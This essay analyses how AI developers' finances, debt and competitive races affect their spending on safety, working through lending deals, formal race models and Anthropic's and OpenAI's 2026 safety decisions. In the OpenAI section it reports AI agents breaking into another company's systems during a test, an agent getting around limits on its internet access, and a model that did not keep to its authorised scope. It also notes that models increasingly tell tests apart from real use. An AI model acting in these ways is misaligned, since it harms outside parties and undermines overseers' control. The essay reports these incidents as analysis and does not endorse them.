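The senior lenders lose nothing as long as Broadcom can pay. Broadcom has said it could owe up to $43 billion on the October deal. Its quarterly report also disclosed a maximum of $29 billion for an unnamed customer's leases, and the date of that arrangement matches Anthropic's first deal. Together the maximums come to $72 billion, which is less than two years of the cash Broadcom's business generates at its recent rate of $10.5 billion a quarter. The cost would almost certainly be lower, because the chips could be resold for something and Broadcom's obligations may not reach both maximums at the same time.

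The rating agency S&P called the first of these backstops a "debt-like obligation" for Broadcom, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom AVGO reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer* warns that guarantors can fail along with the borrowers they support, as bond insurers did in 2008.

Lenders charge much more where Broadcom offers no protection. Most of the senior debt in the first deal paid 5.75 per cent and the junior debt 8.5 per cent, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*. Junior debt in the October deal yielded more than 10 per cent. Junior lenders also charge more because they are repaid last, so only part of the difference is due to Broadcom's protection.

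Suppliers outside these deals would lose future sales and have to find other users for their chips. In OpenAI's case, much of the loss would fall on the partners that borrowed to build its data centres and on those partners' lenders.

### Whether these lenders watch safety

The lenders have little reason to check how carefully Anthropic tests its models. KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* lists the factors that affect the credit risk of such deals. They include cash flow, power costs, the resale value of chips and whether another operator could take over, but not model safety. Investors in the first deal did not even get early access to Anthropic's accounts, according to The Paypers.

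A disaster that stopped Anthropic from paying rent could cost the lenders money, but the better their collateral, the less they would lose. If a dangerous model ruined Anthropic and another developer took over its chips at a good price, the lenders would get most of their money back. If the disaster also led governments to restrict the whole industry, the chips might be worth very little, which gives the junior lenders and Broadcom at least some reason to care about such a disaster.

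Amazon, Google and Microsoft know more about AI than an ordinary lender and sell Claude to their own customers, so they might notice careless testing sooner. They also develop competing models, and Anthropic warned investors that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Broadcom's disclosed remedies cover only the chips. It can take over a lease or arrange a sale, but nothing suggests it could delay a model's release.

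Anthropic's lenders therefore seem to have less influence than the banks in Gilje's oil study. They could make its next chips more expensive, but they appear to have neither the information nor the contractual rights to object to a particular training run.

### Talk of a government backstop

The senior lenders rely on Broadcom much as savers rely on deposit insurance, except that Broadcom has its own money at stake and can refuse to back the next deal. A government guarantee would more closely resemble the insolvent thrifts' situation.

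In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a government backstop could help finance the industry's chips. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout, and argued that other developers would replace any that failed.

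Lenders may expect a rescue despite such denials, as they did in Chile. Anthropic's unprotected debt carries rates of 8.5 per cent and more, which suggests that its lenders do not expect one, since lenders who were sure of a rescue would accept much lower rates. This evidence covers only Anthropic's lenders in 2026, and a government might behave differently if several developers and their suppliers were failing together.

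### Whether any large developer is distressed

None of the three large developers was in financial distress at the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay their bills, and all three could still raise money.

Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments to buy computing make its case less clear-cut than its cash suggests. In the earlier example of the firm with $60 million, the owners preferred the gamble once debt passed about 36 per cent of assets. Investors valued Anthropic's issued shares at about $1.1 trillion when it listed. If the computing were worthless, the full $900 billion would be a burden like debt, equal to about 45 per cent of the value of its assets. If the computing were worth 80 per cent of its price, the burden would be $180 billion, or about 14 per cent.

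The lower figure is more realistic while computing is scarce, and probably still too high. The 36 per cent threshold also came from a project that staked the whole firm, and Anthropic has few opportunities to do that. By doing so, its owners would risk more than a trillion dollars to shift losses onto suppliers and lenders, which is a strong reason for caution.

That could change by about 2029 if Anthropic's sales stalled and chip prices fell. Its shares would be worth much less and its commitments would be a much greater burden, but it would still have enough cash to choose between cutting back and trying something bold. The hurricane study found the most risk-shifting at companies in roughly this condition, weakened but not yet under their lenders' control. OpenAI could get into a different kind of trouble sooner, perhaps by the end of 2027, if its revenue fell well short of its forecast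 and investors refused to make up the difference. It has little debt of its own, so it would face the choices of a start-up running out of cash, though on a far larger scale.

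## Falling behind, running out of money, and AI developers' decisions

A developer with plenty of cash and no debts may still take a long shot because a rival is ahead. Suppose two AI laboratories are competing for a large contract, and the customer will choose whichever has the better model in a year. Laboratory A's model scores 60 on the customer's test and B's scores 50. Ordinary research would add 10 points to each model, so B would lose 70 to 60.

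B could instead try an untested method that also adds 10 points on average, but with very uncertain results. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, B has about a 31 per cent chance of overtaking A. Even if the method added only 5 points on average, B would have a 23 per cent chance, so it would still prefer the method to certain defeat. A should stick to ordinary research, because if it also tried the 10-point method, and the two results were independent, B's chance would rise from 31 to 36 per cent.

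B is in much the same position as the owners of an insolvent firm. Neither gains anything from a safe result, because the owners need enough money to clear the debt and B needs enough points to pass A. Unlike the owners, though, B is gambling with its own money, and it would make the same choice even if it had $100 billion in the bank.

### Laggards and long shots

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, modelled an endless race in which firms choose between research with steady results and research with uncertain results. Under some conditions, the leader chooses the steady kind and the follower chooses the uncertain kind. An earlier paper, *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, also found that the follower is more likely to take the riskier path, even when both paths need the same effort on average.

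Firms can also take risks when they are not losing. In Cabral and Anderson's model in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, two players' choices affect how uncertain their progress is but not its average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under one condition, both take risks while neither is far ahead, and one of them soon comes to dominate.

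A competitor that is behind may also give up. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) finds that a trailing competitor stays in a contest if it is not far behind, because it hopes that a risky move will let it catch up. If no such move is available, even a slight disadvantage makes it drop out.

These models describe research with uncertain results, which need not endanger anyone outside the firm. A laboratory could put all its resources into an unproven design and still test the result thoroughly. A model can predict cuts in safety only if it includes the assumption that skipping precautions helps a developer win.

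### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes that assumption. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

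In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The next team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

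s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which it still wins. This is its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses safety of 0.6 and has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it is 0.1 ahead, the chance is 80 per cent. If it is at least 0.5 ahead, it takes every precaution.

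The leader may neglect safety too, to an extent that depends on its lead. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the least care. A team with capability x then chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams and enmity of 1, a team with capability 0.4 chooses safety of 0.2, and one with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8.

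The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and so does adding teams in these examples. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information about the teams' capabilities does too. But adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than skipping precautions does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

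These results depend on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. If a slightly better score brought only a slightly better chance of winning, teams would gain less by cutting safety to get slightly ahead.

Askell and colleagues point out that a race between AI developers may also have no finish, with developers just trying to stay ahead of one another. In such a race, a front-runner with a larger lead has less reason to give up safety for speed. They add that being first may not be worth much, because later developers can learn from the front-runner's research. But Anthropic depends heavily on revenue from recent models, which suggests that speed is worth a good deal to it.

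Money does not appear in the model, but a richer developer can buy more chips and hire more researchers, which should raise its capability. If the leader has a capability of 1.5, the laggard has 1.0, and enmity is 0.5, the leader takes every precaution. If new investment then raises the laggard's capability to 1.4, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2. New money would help a laggard that was skipping tests because it could not afford them, but in this race it makes a disaster more likely.

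### When a laggard cuts corners

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study races between states that can use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage.

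A simplified version of the argument shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader is certain to win if the laggard waits. The laggard could rush out its own version, which wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise the leader still wins. Losing costs the laggard e, and a disaster costs it 1. Waiting therefore costs e, while rushing costs d + e(1 − w − d) on average, so the laggard prefers to rush if

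e > d/(w + d).

If rushing gives the laggard a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, it rushes when e is above 0.4. A less capable laggard, with a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, rushes only when e is above 0.8.

Safer technology can make this worse. Suppose e is 0.45, w is 0.3, and rushing has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The laggard waits, because it would rush only if e were above 0.5. If engineers reduce the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, the laggard rushes, so the actual risk rises from zero to 20 per cent. Stafford and his co-authors call this risk compensation. Risk compensation would not matter if the engineers could remove almost all of the danger.

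The two race models give different results for close races. Armstrong's group finds that a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable and very hostile laggard becomes less dangerous when it catches up, probably because it can then hope to win without rushing. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once and has no chance to wait and learn.

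Companies probably have less to lose from a rival's success than hostile states do. A developer that comes second can still sell to other customers or merge with the winner, and some developers own part of their rivals. Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, so it would recover some of its losses if Anthropic won. But a founder who thinks a rival would misuse powerful AI may see losing as a disaster in itself.

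### When customers pay for mistakes

Competition can also increase spending on safety, because businesses that use AI models lose money when the models make mistakes. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses goodwill or pays a fine, so it has a reason to do further training on the model itself or to pay the developer for a safer model.

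In the model, each unit of a business's output costs

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b measures how expensive mistakes are. The business collects k examples for safety training, and the developer collects n. Because the developer's examples fit each business less well, ρ is less than 1. The size of β determines how quickly more examples reduce the cost of mistakes. If β is 0.5, a business needs four times as many effective examples to halve it.

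The businesses generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit, because part of what each gains is at its competitors' expense. The developer may spend too little. Suppose ten travel agencies use its model, and extra safety training would cost the developer $8 million and save each agency $1 million. The agencies would save $10 million in total, which is $2 million more than the training costs. But if the developer can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it gets $5 million back and does not do the training. With twenty agencies, it would get $10 million back and do the training.

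Fierce competition between the agencies can also reduce safety spending, because it lowers their profits and so the value of cutting their costs.

In the race models, safety only delays a developer, while in Tsoy's model customers want it. Both can be true of the same developer, since customers notice an unreliable chatbot but not a shortened test for dangerous abilities. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one developer, so it can't show what happens when developers race.

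### What each explanation predicts

Distress, rivalry and limited liability should each lead developers to cut back on safety, but in different circumstances. The table lists a shortage of cash separately from heavy debt because new money affects them differently.

| Explanation | When cuts should come | What developers should cut first | Effect of new money from shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little cash | The runway is short | Work that pays off late | Safety spending recovers |
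| Too much debt | Fixed claims are large compared with assets | Work that makes failure less costly | Small, unless the debt falls too |
| Rivalry | A rival is slightly ahead or close behind | Whatever delays a release | Small, or harmful if it makes the race closer |
| Harm too large to pay for | The possible harm exceeds what the owners can lose | Precautions against the largest disasters | Small, unless the sum is enormous |

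The rivalry row is the least precise because the models differ on whether the laggard or the leader takes more risk, and on whether a close race is safer. Almost any cut to safety by a developer with a serious competitor could seem to fit it.

The possibility of causing more harm than it could pay for should have a fairly constant influence on a developer. This can explain why a developer has always spent too little on preventing the worst disasters, but it explains a sudden change only if the possible harm, or the amount the owners could lose, has also changed.

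### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, so a shortage of cash is an unlikely explanation.

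Anthropic blamed competition and weak regulation for its decision to ease its safety restrictions. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also become less able to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

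Armstrong's model supports this argument only in some races. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.3 ahead and has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it withdraws, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. But if the capabilities are 1.5, 1.4 and 0.9, the leader's withdrawal reduces the chance from 80 per cent to zero, because the new leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution. Whether a pause by Anthropic would help therefore depends partly on how closely matched the other developers are.

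In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply even if it had no rivals. It had expected to be able to tell when a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but the tests were often inconclusive. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

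The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that testing before release has become less reliable for developers in general, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

Anthropic also doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that had promised to pause until it met that standard might have had to pause indefinitely.

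The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The company also sets itself nonbinding public safety goals and must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This condition closely matches the race model, in which a leader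 can be careful only when it is well ahead.

Rivalry therefore fits this decision better than financial distress does, though the company's statements are weak evidence of its motives, because competition is a more respectable reason to give than cost. A company that has just raised $30 billion may also still worry about raising the next $30 billion. If investors would pay less for a developer that might stop work for a year, the pledge could have made future funding harder to get, even though the company wasn't short of money at the time.

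A developer that drops a promise to pause can still choose to pause. Later in 2026, to guard against theft, Anthropic delayed training a new model, though it had a commercial reason for the delay.

### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

OpenAI became more cautious in 2026 while using cash much faster than planned. In July, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

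Another agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to outside tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what OpenAI had authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

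A simple theory that developers cut safety as they use up cash would not predict these decisions. But OpenAI still had enough cash for about two years, so its conduct shows little about what a developer with four months of cash left would do.

The decisions don't fit a simple theory of rivalry either, since each delay gave competitors time to catch up. OpenAI might have thought it had a large enough lead to slow down, as Armstrong's model allows. But outsiders can't easily check that, because different developers lead on different tests and they keep their newest models private.

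OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Its agents had already harmed another company, so customers, courts and regulators could see the danger. Few businesses would trust a model with their accounts or computer systems if it exceeded its authority. Tsoy's argument applies here, since customers would pay less for such a model. These decisions are therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that had not yet harmed anyone and that no customer would notice.

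### How Anthropic divides its computing

Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in a sample week. This figure does not favour any of the explanations, because distress, rivalry and limited liability could each produce a low share, as could a belief that more spending would not help. The timing of changes in the share would help tell them apart. A fall just after a rival's release would suggest rivalry, and a fall as cash ran low would suggest a financing constraint.

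Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for resources. This admission is more informative because the company was not short of money. Chips and experienced researchers take time to find, so even a rich developer may have to choose between safety work and other work.

Computing for safety research can become cheaper in a slump, even if no chips are idle. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and customers would pay $30,000 a year to use each one. If it uses 6,000 of them for safety research, it gives up $180 million a year in sales. If a slump halves what customers will pay, the same research costs it only $90 million.

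In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also accepts that work towards its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". That conflict could come from rivalry, but any company that would rather earn money sooner could face it too.

### Why these cases cannot separate the explanations

A handful of decisions by two companies cannot show whether distress, rivalry or limited liability matters most. If each of the four explanations in the table had a 50 per cent chance of fitting any one decision by luck, a given explanation would have a one in eight chance of fitting three in a row, and the chance that at least one of the four would do so is about 41 per cent. People who know what happened can also adjust an explanation until it fits.

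The causes also tend to move together. A developer that falls behind loses customers, which brings it closer to running out of money and makes investors less willing to help. If it then drops a test, either distress or rivalry could explain it. A developer short of cash can also fall behind because it buys fewer chips. Meanwhile, the possible harm grows as models become more capable, and the industry's spending and competition increase at the same time.

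Even the decisions are not independent of one another. Developers watch one another, deal with the same regulators and compete for the same investors. OpenAI's decisions in August and September both followed incidents involving its own agents, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

Outsiders also see an unrepresentative set of decisions. A company has good reason to announce that it has paused training over safety concerns, but little reason to announce that it has shortened a test from six weeks to four. Public records may contain most of the pauses and few of the cuts to testing. Managers may also act for reasons not listed in the table. At biotechnology firms with only one drug, for example, managers are reluctant to abandon their only project.

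Researchers could get better evidence by adapting the approach of the hurricane study of industrial companies. They would need an event that damaged one developer's finances without changing its place in the race, such as the failure of a bank that held its cash. They could then compare how its testing changed with how testing changed at developers that had used other banks. To study rivalry, they could check whether, after one developer's surprise release, others shortened tests that were already under way.

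Both comparisons would require consistent records, over several years, of how many days and how much computing each developer spent testing each model. Because there are only a few large developers, researchers would also need many such events to tell a real effect from chance.
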